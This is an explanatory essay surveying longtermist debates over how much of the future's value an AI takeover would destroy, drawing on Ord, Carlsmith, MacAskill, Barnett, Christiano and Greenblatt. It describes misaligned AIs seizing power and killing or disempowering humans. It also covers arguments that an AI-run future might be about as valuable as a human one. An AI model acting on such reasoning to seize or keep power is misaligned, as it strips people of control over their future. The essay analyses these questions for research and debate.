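# How much of the future's value an AI takeover would destroy: the views of longtermist effective altruists

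## Does an AI takeover count as an existential catastrophe?

Effective altruism is a social movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to help others as much as possible. Some members work on global poverty or the treatment of animals. Others are drawn to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. Their argument starts from how large the future could be. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the movement, told the Future of Life Institute's podcast on *The Precipice* (2020) that a civilisation able to cross about seven light years in one hop could settle the entire galaxy, where some stars will still be burning in ten trillion years. Longtermists call all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever use the cosmic endowment. Even a small part of it could support vastly more good lives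 than there are people alive today.

Artificial intelligence matters to longtermists partly because it may settle who uses that endowment. An AI system is misaligned if its aims depart from what its developers or humanity intended. In an AI takeover, misaligned systems seize effectively all power from humans, whether or not humans survive. Longtermists agree that this would be terrible for the people alive at the time, but they disagree about the value of what comes afterwards, because the AIs would probably go on to do science, build industry and settle other stars. They would then be a replacement civilisation, which means any civilisation of AIs, another evolved species or aliens that uses the resources humans would have used. Many arguments in this debate assume total utilitarianism, on which the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. A total utilitarian who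 thinks that AIs can have well-being cannot assume that the future loses its value when humans lose power.

Three events can each happen without the others: human extinction, the permanent loss of human control (people lose, against their will, the power to decide what happens next) and the loss of most of the future's value. Discussions of AI risk often treat them as one because all three happen in the best-known story, in which a superintelligent machine kills everyone, keeps power permanently and turns the universe into something worthless, such as paperclips.

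Human extinction, an AI takeover and the loss of most of the future's value can each happen without the other two. Suppose people gradually and deliberately hand over to digital descendants who carry on everything their makers cared about, and the last biological human dies of old age. Homo sapiens is extinct, but nobody has seized power and the future is as good as ever. Suppose instead that AIs seize power, leave people to live comfortably on Earth, and build a civilisation among the stars as happy and just as any that humans would have built. Humans have permanently lost control, but they survive and the future is still as valuable. Or suppose industrial civilisation collapses and never recovers, and a few million poor farmers govern themselves until the sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. No AI has taken over and humans have survived the collapse, but almost everything the future might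 have held is lost.

The comfortable takeover may be very unlikely, but it is logically possible, so anyone who infers from "AI will take over" that "the future will be worth little" needs an argument for that inference.

### Ord's definition

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens that potential. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) sorts these catastrophes by what they lock in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world with "civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form ..." (unrecoverable dystopia). Ord explained the idea to the Future of Life Institute by describing a huge cloud of trajectories that humanity could follow, some of them extraordinarily good. Extinction leaves only one possible future, because no human choices remain,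 while collapse and dystopia leave a few meagre ones.

In 2020 Ord put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at 1 in 10, and the total from all sources at roughly 1 in 6, as AlterNet reported in *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe within 100 years* (2020). The AI figure predates the present generation of systems. It is the chance of catastrophe, not of takeover, which people often miss when they quote it. It already includes Ord's judgement about how bad the outcomes would be, so it is not evidence that takeovers are catastrophic.

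Loss of human control is not one of Ord's three kinds of existential catastrophe. A takeover that people survive, with technology and industry still running, would be an existential catastrophe only if it counted as an unrecoverable dystopia. Whether it does depends on whose potential the definition covers.

### Are the new rulers part of "humanity"?

Ord focused on humans because they are "the only beings we know of that are responsive to moral reasons", but he did not mean that only they count. He added that if we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, "the term 'humanity' in my definition should be taken to include them". Michael Aird discussed the passage at length in a post for Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies existential risk.

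Humans would have given rise to any AIs that seized power, unlike a new intelligent species that might evolve after our extinction, which Ord told the Future of Life Institute he did not want to count. Whether the AIs qualify also depends on the harder question of what makes something a moral agent. A superintelligence would easily qualify if a moral agent only has to be able to follow a moral argument, but a misaligned AI probably would not if the agent must also be motivated by it. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Greater intelligence would not lead it to see that it ought to try to win, or to reduce poverty, even after it had learned what people mean by "good". Ord's description of beings who can examine the world and decide to do what is best fits the more demanding standard better.

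Both readings have uncomfortable implications. On the demanding reading, the AIs are not part of humanity and disempowered people can achieve next to nothing, so a takeover destroys humanity's potential whatever the AIs do next. An AI might fill galaxies with happy minds because its training happened to leave it fond of them, without ever responding to a moral reason. Even this comfortable takeover would count as an existential catastrophe, though the future would lose very little of its value.

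On the lenient reading, the AIs are part of humanity, and a takeover redistributes power within it. Whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe then depends on whether this enlarged humanity keeps its potential, which is hard to define. Ord deliberately left open how a set of possible futures determines potential, but he suggested two options: the value of the best future still open to us, or the expected value of the future if we followed the best possible policy. Carlsmith points out in a footnote that a totalitarian regime or ruling AIs could still choose a wonderful future, just as he could jump out of a window, but they won't. If a future counts as open merely because those in power could choose it, no takeover by AIs that count as part of humanity could destroy potential. An obvious fix is to define an existential catastrophe as a drastic drop in the future's expected value,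 but then bad news alone could count as one, such as the discovery that the universe is much smaller than we thought. Carlsmith does not try to resolve the problem.

Ord came closest to an answer when the Future of Life Institute asked him whether our descendants would still be human. He said he would count digital beings who replaced us as long as they could realise one of the best trajectories open to us, but would not count a successor with very little value. He meant a replacement that people carefully choose, not one that AIs impose. If we apply his test to takeover, we cannot use the definition of existential catastrophe as a premise, because whether the AIs belong to humanity then depends on how much value they could realise, which is in dispute.

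Aird tried to make the definition more explicit by describing an existential catastrophe as the destruction of the long-term potential that humanity "(or its 'descendants')" has to cause morally valuable outcomes. He considered but rejected a simpler wording, the destruction of the long-term potential for value in the universe. Under that wording, human extinction might not count as an existential catastrophe, because moral agents unrelated to us might make good use of the resources we left behind. These could be extraterrestrials, or a new intelligent species that arises on Earth after humans die out or leave.

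Keeping Ord's definition has the opposite drawback, which Aird openly accepted. In theory, an existential catastrophe might not be overwhelmingly bad, or even bad at all, depending partly on who else would use "our part" of the universe. He thought this oddity was tolerable because the possibility of unrelated moral agents should not, in practice, much affect how strongly we value reducing existential risk. That seems fair for aliens, who may be absent or very far away. It seems less reassuring for AI takeover, because a takeover guarantees that an AI will be there to use the resources.

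The older definition by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Aird quotes, also leaves open whether an AI takeover counts. It covers threats that "Earth-originating intelligent life" will die out too early or permanently lose most of its capacity for "desirable future development". AIs built on Earth are intelligent and originate there. Unless one denies that they are "life", a takeover that kills every human is not extinction in Bostrom's sense. Whether it is an existential catastrophe then depends on how much "desirable" development remains possible.

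### Carlsmith's last premise

Carlsmith's report, written at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known attempt to estimate the probability that an AI takeover would be a catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) presents his argument as a leading formulation and keeps the step from takeover to catastrophe as a separate premise, called "Catastrophe". His full argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. He assigns each one a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance that all the premises hold.

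| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build, at feasible cost, highly capable AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that engage in it but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended, high-impact ways (over $1 trillion of damage) | 65% | 14% |
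| This scales to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to above 10%. The last premise lowers the risk only from 5.4% to 5.1%, whereas a reader who gave it a 50% chance would end up at 2.7%. Yet Carlsmith says he hasn't "thought about this one very much", and his section on it is short.

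Loosely following Ord, Carlsmith counts as an existential catastrophe any event that drastically reduces the value of the trajectories along which human civilisation could realistically develop. He grants that someone optimistic about the future that misaligned AIs would create should see their takeover as much less bad. He supports his 95% estimate mostly by replying to one source of that optimism, the belief that sufficiently intelligent minds converge on similar goals. One possible reason for convergence is that those goals are objectively right and therefore motivating. Carlsmith considers this a bad reason to expect convergence and uses a chess program to illustrate why. Another is that cooperation benefits even agents with different aims. He finds this harder to assess but unwise to rely on, because AIs much more powerful than humans would have little to gain from being nice to them,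 and strategic, intelligent humans have a record of committing atrocities.

Carlsmith lists other grounds for optimism but doesn't develop them. The AIs might be conscious by default, feel pleasure, satisfy their own preferences, or have goals that partly overlap with ours. Later writers have debated these possibilities, and a reader who takes them seriously will want more argument than his report gives before settling on 95%.

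He also gives a different kind of reason, which is that the disempowerment in his premise is *unintentional*. Sharing power with AIs, especially conscious and cooperative ones, may ultimately be the right path for humanity, and he accepts that such AIs could have just claims to political rights. But people should choose that path deliberately, once they understand what is at stake, and AIs that force it on them take the choice away. This is a strong reason to prevent a takeover, but a weaker reason to believe that the future after one would be nearly worthless, because an outcome people didn't choose can still be good.

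### The 2025 Debate Week

Longtermists faced the same difficulty when the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion site, held an Existential Choices Debate Week from 17 to 23 March 2025. Users marked on a scale how strongly they agreed or disagreed with a motion that Toby Tremlett (2025) set out in *Announcing: Existential Choices Debate Week*. The motion was that extra work does more good by "reducing the chance of our extinction" than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". In a footnote, Tremlett explained that "our" referred to Earth-originating intelligent life, because most of the expected value of the future probably lies in worlds where digital minds flourish.

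The footnote moved AI takeover from one side of the debate to the other. If AIs kill everyone and carry on, Earth-originating intelligence has survived, so preventing this counts as work on the value of the future. Two users who wanted the same work done could therefore vote on opposite sides, depending on whether they accepted the footnote. William Kiely objected in the comments collected in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett 2025) that it "completely changes the meaning of the statement". He ignored it and voted fairly strongly in favour. Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted it and voted against. He thought that AI risk deserved the most attention of all, but that it was almost entirely a matter of improving futures in which "we" survive, "even if all the humans die".

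So the vote is weak evidence of how bad longtermists think a takeover would be. The organisers' round-up, *Best of: Existential Choices Week*, showed the final distribution as an image, with no tally in the text. Positions in the comments range from fairly strong agreement (Kiely) to one unit short of full disagreement (another user).

Ryan Greenblatt had raised this problem earlier, under Tremlett's announcement. He guessed that a misaligned takeover would kill basically all humans within a century in only about a third of cases, and asked whether the other cases would count as extinction. Tremlett replied that he was not sure. He later added a note that a world of conscious AIs living good lives would not count as extinction, even if those AIs had killed all the humans. During the week, he leaned towards adding that human extinction caused by AIs with no consciousness or moral value would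 count. In the discussion thread, Cotton-Barratt objected to including a judgement about moral value in the definition, because people who deny that there are moral facts might never agree on whether an extinction had taken place. He also asked how the definition would apply to a world with a small amount of moral value in one component of the ruling AI.

The probabilities of extinction that participants gave in Tremlett (2025), *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, depended heavily on whether they counted surviving AIs. A user posting as finm put the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life this century at much less than 1%, partly because he found it hard to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI survivors. The philosopher William MacAskill gave 1–5% for a slightly different outcome: a point of no return this century, after which humans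 and most other mammals are dead and no technological species ever evolves again. Greg Colbourn, a donor to the campaign group Pause AI, said about 90% on the default trajectory. Colbourn is more pessimistic about AI than most people, but a large part of the gap between his estimate and finm's arises because he thinks AI successors would probably not matter morally and so does not count their survival.

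In a comment under the announcement, Dan Keys doubted that the two options were really alternatives. Avoiding a serious car crash is good both because the crash might kill you and because it might ruin your life if you survived, and he wrote that preventing a takeover could likewise be the best work on both counts. In the discussion thread, Cotton-Barratt suggested using a typology of MacAskill's instead, which separates making sure that there is a future at all, and making it more likely that humans control it, from making futures better, whether humans or AIs are in charge. This groups preventing takeover with preventing extinction, so nobody has to decide first whether the AIs count as "us". It treats how much a human-controlled future is worth compared with an AI-controlled one as a separate question.

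## MacAskill on takeover as a change of who runs the future

MacAskill had already separated these questions in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), his introduction to longtermism for general readers. He discussed AI takeover in the chapter on value lock-in, the point at which the values that govern civilisation stop changing, rather than in the one on extinction. He wrote that it is a mistake to bundle takeover with the risks of human extinction, as people often do, because what is at stake is "not whether civilisation continues but which civilisation continues". He left open how good or bad an AI civilisation would be.

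The book distinguishes between making civilisation last longer, for instance by preventing extinction, and improving it while it lasts, for instance by stopping bad values from becoming permanent. If an AI takeover replaces one civilisation with another, preventing it counts as improving civilisation.

In an endnote, MacAskill put the chance of a takeover this century at about 3%. Kelsey Piper, in a review also titled *What We Owe The Future*, wrote that most longtermists are substantially more pessimistic. She took MacAskill to expect that people will know how to give AIs goals but choose parochial twenty-first-century ones. She thought it more likely that people would not know how to set the goals, in which case the priority is "making sure humanity gets a future at all". This disagreement is about how likely a takeover is, and they could still agree on how much value one would destroy.

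### Surviving and Flourishing

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill (2025) measures outcomes against the best feasible future, which he defines as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. He defines Surviving as the probability that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, and Flourishing as the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, as a share of the best feasible future's value. If failing to survive leaves a future worth about nothing, the future's expected value is Surviving × Flourishing.

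MacAskill's worked example sets Surviving at 80% and Flourishing at 10%, which he says is close to his own view. Multiplying these gives a future worth 8% of the best feasible one. Removing every risk of catastrophe would raise Surviving to 100% and the product to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Raising Flourishing to 100% instead would bring the product to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating all risk of catastrophe.

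In general, the ratio of the two gains is S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F), where S is Surviving and F is Flourishing. It reaches 361 when S is 95% and F is 5%, and almost 10,000 when S is 99% and F is 1%. MacAskill concludes only that work on Flourishing and work on Surviving are roughly comparable in value, not that the former is 36 times as valuable. The ratio compares the gains from solving each problem completely, which nobody can do, and he thinks progress on Flourishing is probably harder to make.

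Fin Moorhouse co-wrote two of the essays and helped make the case for a low figure. He and MacAskill compare reaching a near-best future to sailing to an uninhabited island. They think the island is small, because a future could be wonderful by today's standards and still fall far short of what is possible. They also think future people are unlikely to steer towards it.

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives an example of how few possible futures might be very good. Critical-level theorists, unlike total utilitarians, count an extra happy life as an improvement only if its well-being exceeds some threshold. Their best future might have about 1% of the value that total utilitarians think possible, and they might judge the total utilitarians' best future actively bad. A civilisation that chose the wrong theory could lose almost all the value it might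 have achieved without noticing.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse allow that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if those systems converged on the right moral view and were motivated to act on it.

### Replacement civilisations

In the fourth essay, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill replies to people who think that almost nothing we do will have lasting effects. They often make an exception for extinction, because it seems to determine whether our part of the universe will contain any civilisation. Someone can believe that having a civilisation is better than having none without being able to predict what it will be like.

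MacAskill thinks that preventing human extinction mostly changes who lives in our part of the cosmos. If humans died out but most other mammals did not, he thinks it more than 50% likely that another species would rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. If no species did, or if all life on Earth had died, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the cosmos at around 50%. Preventing extinction therefore improves the long-run future only if these replacements would not be much better than us. Someone who doubts that we can predict how good they would be might assume they would be as good as us, in which case preventing extinction is still worthwhile but worth perhaps 75% less than it first appeared.

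The 75% follows if both chances are exactly 50%, because the region then stays empty a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5). With a 75% chance that something fills the gap, the threshold for "much better" is a third better than humans, since at that point extinction loses no expected long-run value. Both chances are rough estimates, and MacAskill notes that whatever ended intelligent life here would probably also threaten the Earth's long-term habitability, which makes a successor species less likely.

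His argument about AI takeover needs no guess about evolution or aliens, because the replacement is already present:

1. After disempowering or killing humanity, the AIs would probably go on to build a growing civilisation.
2. A takeover therefore changes which civilisation there is, and not whether there is one.
3. So it is bad for the long run only if the AI civilisation would be worse than the human one.
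4. People who think it hopeless to predict or influence how good a civilisation will be cannot make that judgement, so they cannot count preventing takeover as a predictable improvement to the long run.

MacAskill suspects that most readers think the AI civilisation would be worse. If so, they accept that an event this century can predictably change the quality of the future, and he sees no strong reason to accept this about AI takeover but not about, say, whether America or China becomes the hegemon. In this argument, the long-run badness of takeover depends on the judgement that the AI civilisation would be worse, but the argument includes no estimate of how much worse.

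The opening essay of the series seems to conflict with this. In it, MacAskill groups misaligned takeover with extinction as a source of "roughly zero-value" futures, and gives permanent disempowerment as an example of failing to survive. The two essays are consistent if AI civilisations would be nearly worthless, but then MacAskill is assuming in the first essay the judgement that he says is needed in the fourth. A takeover that led to a future worth 10% of the best feasible one would be as good, in the long run, as the expected outcome of survival in his example. Such a takeover would count as a failure to survive by his list of examples, but not if survival means avoiding a near-total loss of value.

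### The loss as a subtraction

Let F be the value of a human-run future and v the value of an AI-run one, both as shares of the best feasible future. The long-run loss from a takeover is F − v. In the table, F is 10% and v takes four illustrative values, which are not anyone's estimates. The last column rests on the assumption that the whole 20% risk in MacAskill's example comes from takeover.

| Value of the AI-run future (v) | Loss as a share of the best feasible future | Loss as a share of the likely human future | Gain from removing a 20% risk, as a share of the best feasible future |
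|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100% | 2% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12% | −2% (a gain) | −20% (a gain) | −0.4% (a loss) |

The top row reproduces MacAskill's figure of 2%. The benefit of preventing takeover would halve if AIs did half as well as humans, and disappear if they did equally well, as the economist Matthew Barnett has argued they might. If they did slightly better, preventing takeover would make the long-run future slightly worse, regardless of its effect on people alive today.

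In the top row, a takeover destroys either a tenth of the future's value or all of it, depending on the baseline. Both figures are correct. The likely human future is the natural baseline for measuring what a takeover would take away. The best feasible future is more useful for comparing takeover with other ways of falling short, such as humans keeping control and wasting most of what they have. Changing the baseline does not change how any two actions rank, if both are measured the same way.

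The loss from takeover is the expected value of the human future minus v. Subtracting v from the value of the best feasible future instead overstates the loss. If an AI-run future is worth 5% of the best feasible future and the expected human future is worth 10%, takeover loses 5 percentage points, although the AI-run future falls 95 points short of the best.

People who agree about how much value AIs would create can still disagree enormously about how much a takeover would destroy, because they expect different things of humans. In an endnote to *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of civilisation's survival at less than 1% of the value of the best feasible future. He reported that Ord gave something like even odds of a future close to the best if we avoid major catastrophe over the next few centuries. If AIs would create nothing of value, a takeover would destroy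 less than 1% of the best feasible future's value on MacAskill's figure and about 50% on Ord's.

The relevant F is also the value of human-run futures that narrowly escape takeover, which may be lower than the average. MacAskill borrows Philip Trammell's point that a world in need of saving is more likely to be uncoordinated, badly directed or vulnerable. If human-run futures that narrowly escape takeover are worth 6% rather than 10%, a takeover with v at 5% loses 1 percentage point of value rather than 5. But a badly coordinated world might also build worse AIs, which would lower v.

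Combining the subtraction with the replacement argument implies that a takeover can be worse for the long run than human extinction, even if the AIs let people live. Suppose a pandemic kills every human but there is a 75% chance that an equally good civilisation replaces ours. The region then keeps an expected value of 7.5%. MacAskill notes that an AI civilisation would plausibly stop aliens from settling here, and it could presumably prevent a new species from building a rival civilisation on Earth. On these assumptions, a takeover is worse than the pandemic unless v exceeds 7.5%.

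### Objections to treating AIs as another set of rulers

MacAskill considers the reply that human-run futures, however different, are far more similar to one another than to AI-run ones. He cites several writings in support of this reply, including Carlsmith's on the fragility of value, the idea that a future shaped by slightly wrong values might contain almost nothing worthwhile. He answers that human-run futures probably still vary dramatically in value.

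That is a good defence of the claim that it matters which humans are in charge, but it does not show that v is close to F. Human-run futures could range from worthless to near-best, with an average of 10%, while nearly all AI-run futures were worthless. MacAskill would then be right about the variation, but a takeover would still destroy nearly all of the future's expected value. Similarity between human-run futures is weak evidence that this is the case, though, because two of them could have the same music, families and laws but differ a hundredfold in how many happy minds they supported.

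Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea that AI rule would be merely a different kind of civilisation. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they expect superintelligence to produce outcomes "horrifying from a cosmopolitan perspective", meaning one broad enough to value very strange alien civilisations. On their view, v is low even for a judge with no special attachment to humans.

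The value of an AI-run future, v, could also be negative. Multiplying Surviving by Flourishing gives the right answer only if a failed future is worth about zero, and a civilisation that filled space with suffering would be worse than an empty universe. If v is −5% and the value of the human-run future, F, is 10%, the loss from a takeover is 15 points, which is more than the human-run future was worth. Human-run futures can be terrible too. If F were −2% and v were −5%, the loss would still be 3 points, but expressing it as a share of the likely human future's value would make no sense.

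MacAskill takes such futures seriously, and in draft work he gives suffering about four to ten times the weight of happiness. But he suspects that pursuing very good futures is generally a higher priority, because he expects civilisations to create bad things less often than they miss chances to create good ones, and because the risks of vast suffering are hard to reduce. Someone who gives suffering more weight could accept the same predictions and judge takeover differently.

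He also sets aside whether a great future must come about through a just or legitimate process. If it must, v would be lower for AIs that seized power by force than their later conduct alone would suggest.

The economist Robin Hanson raised a different doubt in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his review of *What We Owe the Future*, about whether any ruler's values would last. He argued that immortality would not be enough to preserve them, because firms and nations can outlive their members while their values change greatly, and software decays even though it needs no body. Even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. If competition eventually pushed human and AI civilisations towards the same values, F − v would shrink to the difference in the value they had produced before then.

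*Persistent Path-Dependence* contains MacAskill's fullest answer. A dominant power could train an AI to enforce a constitution, put it in control of the military and police, store copies in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted. He also thinks it more likely than not that defenders could hold a star system against attackers, who would have to move resources across light years in plain view. The first owners might then keep their stars indefinitely, even against aliens. AIs that had seized power could use the same methods. These methods make lasting AI rule plausible, but only if the AIs can specify their own values well enough to preserve them.

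### Against Maxipok

MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against all-or-nothing thinking in the Forethought paper *Beyond Existential Risk*, which Forethought summarises in *Against Maxipok*. Maxipok is Bostrom's rule that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Suppose a world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but lock in authoritarian control, making all future civilisation 5% less valuable. Maxipok favours the government, even though it would lower the future's expected value from 99 to 95, where 100 is the value of a future with neither extinction nor authoritarian control.

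The rule makes sense if, whatever we do, possible futures fall into two sharp clusters, one very good and the other about as bad as extinction. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. One argument for it is that any society competent enough to survive will move towards the best arrangement. They reply that an immortal dictator, whether an uploaded human or an AI, might learn what is good and not care. Another argument is that there is a low limit to how good a future can be, which most surviving civilisations would reach. But there is probably no limit to how bad a future can be, so the distribution would have a long negative tail, and preventing extinction could make the future worse on average.

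The argument most relevant to takeover is that the best use of resources might create orders of magnitude more value than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi call this use "valorium". If it exists, a civilisation will either pursue it and do enormously well, or pursue something else and achieve comparatively little. They cite a survey in which over half of people rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But psychologists have also found that perceived intensity often rises only with the logarithm of a stimulus. They would not bet on valorium, since neither finding is much evidence about value on a cosmic scale.

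Even if valorium exists, different groups may control different stars. A future that devotes a third of its resources to valorium is worth about a third as much as one that devotes all of them, which makes intermediate values of v easier to imagine. A single AI indifferent to everything we value might leave v at zero, but AIs that left humans a tenth of the stars could preserve roughly a tenth of the value humans would have achieved with all of them. MacAskill and Assadi add that we should be uncertain between theories on which futures cluster and those on which they don't, and that averaging the two puts some probability on intermediate values.

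A defender of Maxipok could make the weaker claim that most, though not all, permanent changes for the worse leave less than a tenth of the value otherwise available. This may well be true of AI takeover, but supporting it requires an account of what the AIs would want.

MacAskill and Assadi propose that longtermists work on "grand challenges", events where the surrounding decisions could change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. Takeover easily meets that threshold on most assumptions. Given the 3% chance of takeover in *What We Owe the Future*, decisions that removed the whole risk would meet it unless an AI-run future differed in value from a human-run one by less than about a thirtieth. Forethought still lists preventing "all-out AI takeover" among the traditional ways of reducing existential risk, and says that rejecting Maxipok doesn't make such work less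 valuable in absolute terms.

In June 2026 Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous blogger and visiting scholar at Forethought, made a more radical argument in a personal guest post. The post compares a world that pursues the correct values, a world that compromises between reasonable moral theories, and the unguided world humans would create by default. The blogger guesses that each is worth less than a tenth of the one before, so the default human future would be worth less than 1% of the best one. The blogger concludes that people should eventually hand most important decisions to AIs that reflect on moral questions and change their values in response to good arguments.

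The proposal is to hand control deliberately to AIs that have passed tests of alignment, coherence and philosophical ability, so it is not a defence of takeover. But it complicates the value of F, because human control preserves the chance that people will later choose such a transfer. If that chance were 5% and the result were near-best, it would add almost 5 points to F, several times what the blogger expects from the human default. A misaligned AI that seized power first could destroy that option, unless it was willing to reflect and change its aims.

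## Would AI rulers create less value than human ones?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised the question in a 2018 post. He imagined AIs spreading through the universe and achieving their goals, and saw two ways this could be good. The AIs might want what we want, or they might want something different that we should be glad for them to have. He spent most of his time on the first possibility, but thought the second was a plausible plan B. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, an essay from the 2023 AI Safety Camp, later analysed his post.

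Many people feel that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano thought this intuition came from comparing AIs to the children we raise, when it would be just as accurate to compare them to the corporations we create. An automated PepsiCo might spread through space maximising profit, or some distorted version of it, and it is far from obvious that this would have any value. He didn't think either comparison was close to the truth, but the second shows how much the intuition depends on the first.

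Christiano also warned against confusing whether an AI's welfare matters for its own sake with whether its goals would be good to achieve. An AI could suffer terribly and still have worthless goals. The goals matter more for the long-run future because they determine what happens to all the other stars and galaxies. He worried that compassionate people would go from caring about an AI's welfare to endorsing whatever it wanted, especially once companies could build AIs that were very good at seeming sympathetic.

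Christiano called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather put it in charge than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must produce at least 90% as much value as an aligned AI would. One candidate was a civilisation that evolved inside a simulation of Earth. Its members would come from much the same process as us, and the golden rule suggests treating them as we would want to be treated in their place. He admitted that this was an implausible way to build AI. The example supports the claim that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, but it is little evidence about the ones companies are likely to build. Even if we knew how to build a good successor, he would prefer aligned AI, because people who keep control can still hand it over later.

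### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, argued that total utilitarians have much weaker reasons to prefer human rulers than they suppose:

1. Total utilitarianism does not favour human preferences, so making AIs want what humans want adds no value in itself.
2. Unaligned AIs will probably be conscious, so their satisfaction would count.
3. Developers train AIs largely on human data, so the AIs will probably pick up human concepts of what is valuable, even if their preferences differ from ours.
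4. Few humans are total utilitarians, and many human moral intuitions conflict with creating as much well-being as possible.
5. It is therefore unclear whether aligned AIs would create more value than unaligned ones, and alignment work is plausibly about neutral for a total utilitarian.

The first premise is correct, but it gives the conclusion little support without the other three. Total utilitarians still care a great deal about what rulers' preferences cause, including how many happy minds exist.

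In support of the fourth, Barnett notes that most people show little desire to add conscious beings to the universe, apart from having children, which is becoming less common. When people do create conscious beings, they mostly do it to use them, as when they raise animals for meat. Most people also want to keep wild habitats natural, although a total utilitarian might prefer to cover them with data centres full of happy minds. Barnett expects people with aligned AIs to spend most of their wealth on comfort for themselves and their families. Whether the AIs working for them were conscious would depend mainly on whether conscious AIs produced goods more efficiently than non-conscious ones, as it would in an economy run by unaligned AIs.

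Barnett used "unaligned" in a milder sense than many readers assumed. He compared unaligned AIs to employees, who don't share all their employer's aims but are usually docile and fit into the surrounding culture. He pointed out that companies would keep training their AIs to behave acceptably even if every alignment researcher quit tomorrow. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who debated him under the post, said he might agree with Barnett about such AIs but would call them the result of fairly successful alignment. This limits what Barnett's argument can show about takeover, since an AI that seizes power is no longer docile.

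### Would the AIs be conscious?

Barnett's main evidence for the second premise comes from evolution. Many people believe that octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness arose separately in such different brains, it is probably not rare. Barnett adds that biology matters little in most theories of consciousness. On global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when a mind broadcasts it widely among its specialised processes, which a computer could also do.

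Soares believes nearly the opposite. He thinks having "somebody home" is a fairly contingent accident of our evolutionary history. To show that a powerful system need not feel anything, he imagines a time machine that tries a random sequence of actions and resets the universe unless the result is full of paperclips. It would steer the world towards paperclips very effectively without thinking at all. He put the probability that many technologically advanced alien species are sentient, rather than few, at 25–33%, and saw about a one-in-four chance that his model contained huge mistakes. He expects AIs built with anything like current methods to resemble us less than evolved aliens do.

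The time machine example shows that steering the future doesn't require consciousness in principle. But nobody can build a time machine, and a physical mind that has to learn and plan may be different. The octopus example doesn't settle the question either, because animals evolved under constraints that AI developers don't face. Shah pointed out in the comments that an animal has to learn and think with the same brain, and suggested that pleasure and pain might solve that problem. In standard AI training, a separate process adjusts the network, which never receives its reward as an input. Shah put perhaps a 20% chance on some explanation along these lines, and called the number very made-up.

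Whether an AI ruler is itself conscious also matters less than the debate might suggest. An unconscious ruler might fill galaxies with happy minds, while a conscious one with no interest in creating them would add only its own well-being. Christiano told a commenter that if we don't endorse what an AI wants, any conscious minds it produces as by-products probably won't add much value, because nobody will be optimising for them.

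### Deliberate value and by-products

Greenblatt similarly argued against Barnett that nearly all the future's value, as a total utilitarian measures it, will come from people or AIs who are trying to create it. A mind designed to have the best possible experiences could contain vastly more value per unit of computation than one designed to run a factory. Greenblatt also expects the economy to need only a tiny fraction of the available computation, and only some of the minds in the economy to matter morally.

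On this view, most people don't need to be utilitarians, as long as some are and can buy the resources they need. Greenblatt imagines that people with 10% of the wealth want to do as much good as possible, while everyone else competes for status. The status-seekers might bid up the price of land on Earth and the most impressive-looking stars, leaving the altruists to buy most of the computation cheaply. He also notes that the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they claim is altruism, and guesses that these fractions will grow.

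Some AIs could be altruists too, and Greenblatt compares them with human altruists. He sets aside selfishness and thoughtlessness because they would reduce the value of AI-run and human-run futures alike. He expects thoughtful humans to converge substantially on something like his own, roughly utilitarian views. He expects less agreement with AIs, because current training methods may give them messy and specific values that leave out things we care about. Even if two agents both want to create good experiences, they may disagree about which are best. Greenblatt guesses that, by one agent's standards, the other's creations could easily be 100 times less valuable per unit of computation. An AI civilisation would then need 100 times as much computation to match the value of ours, but it would have only the same galaxies to work with.

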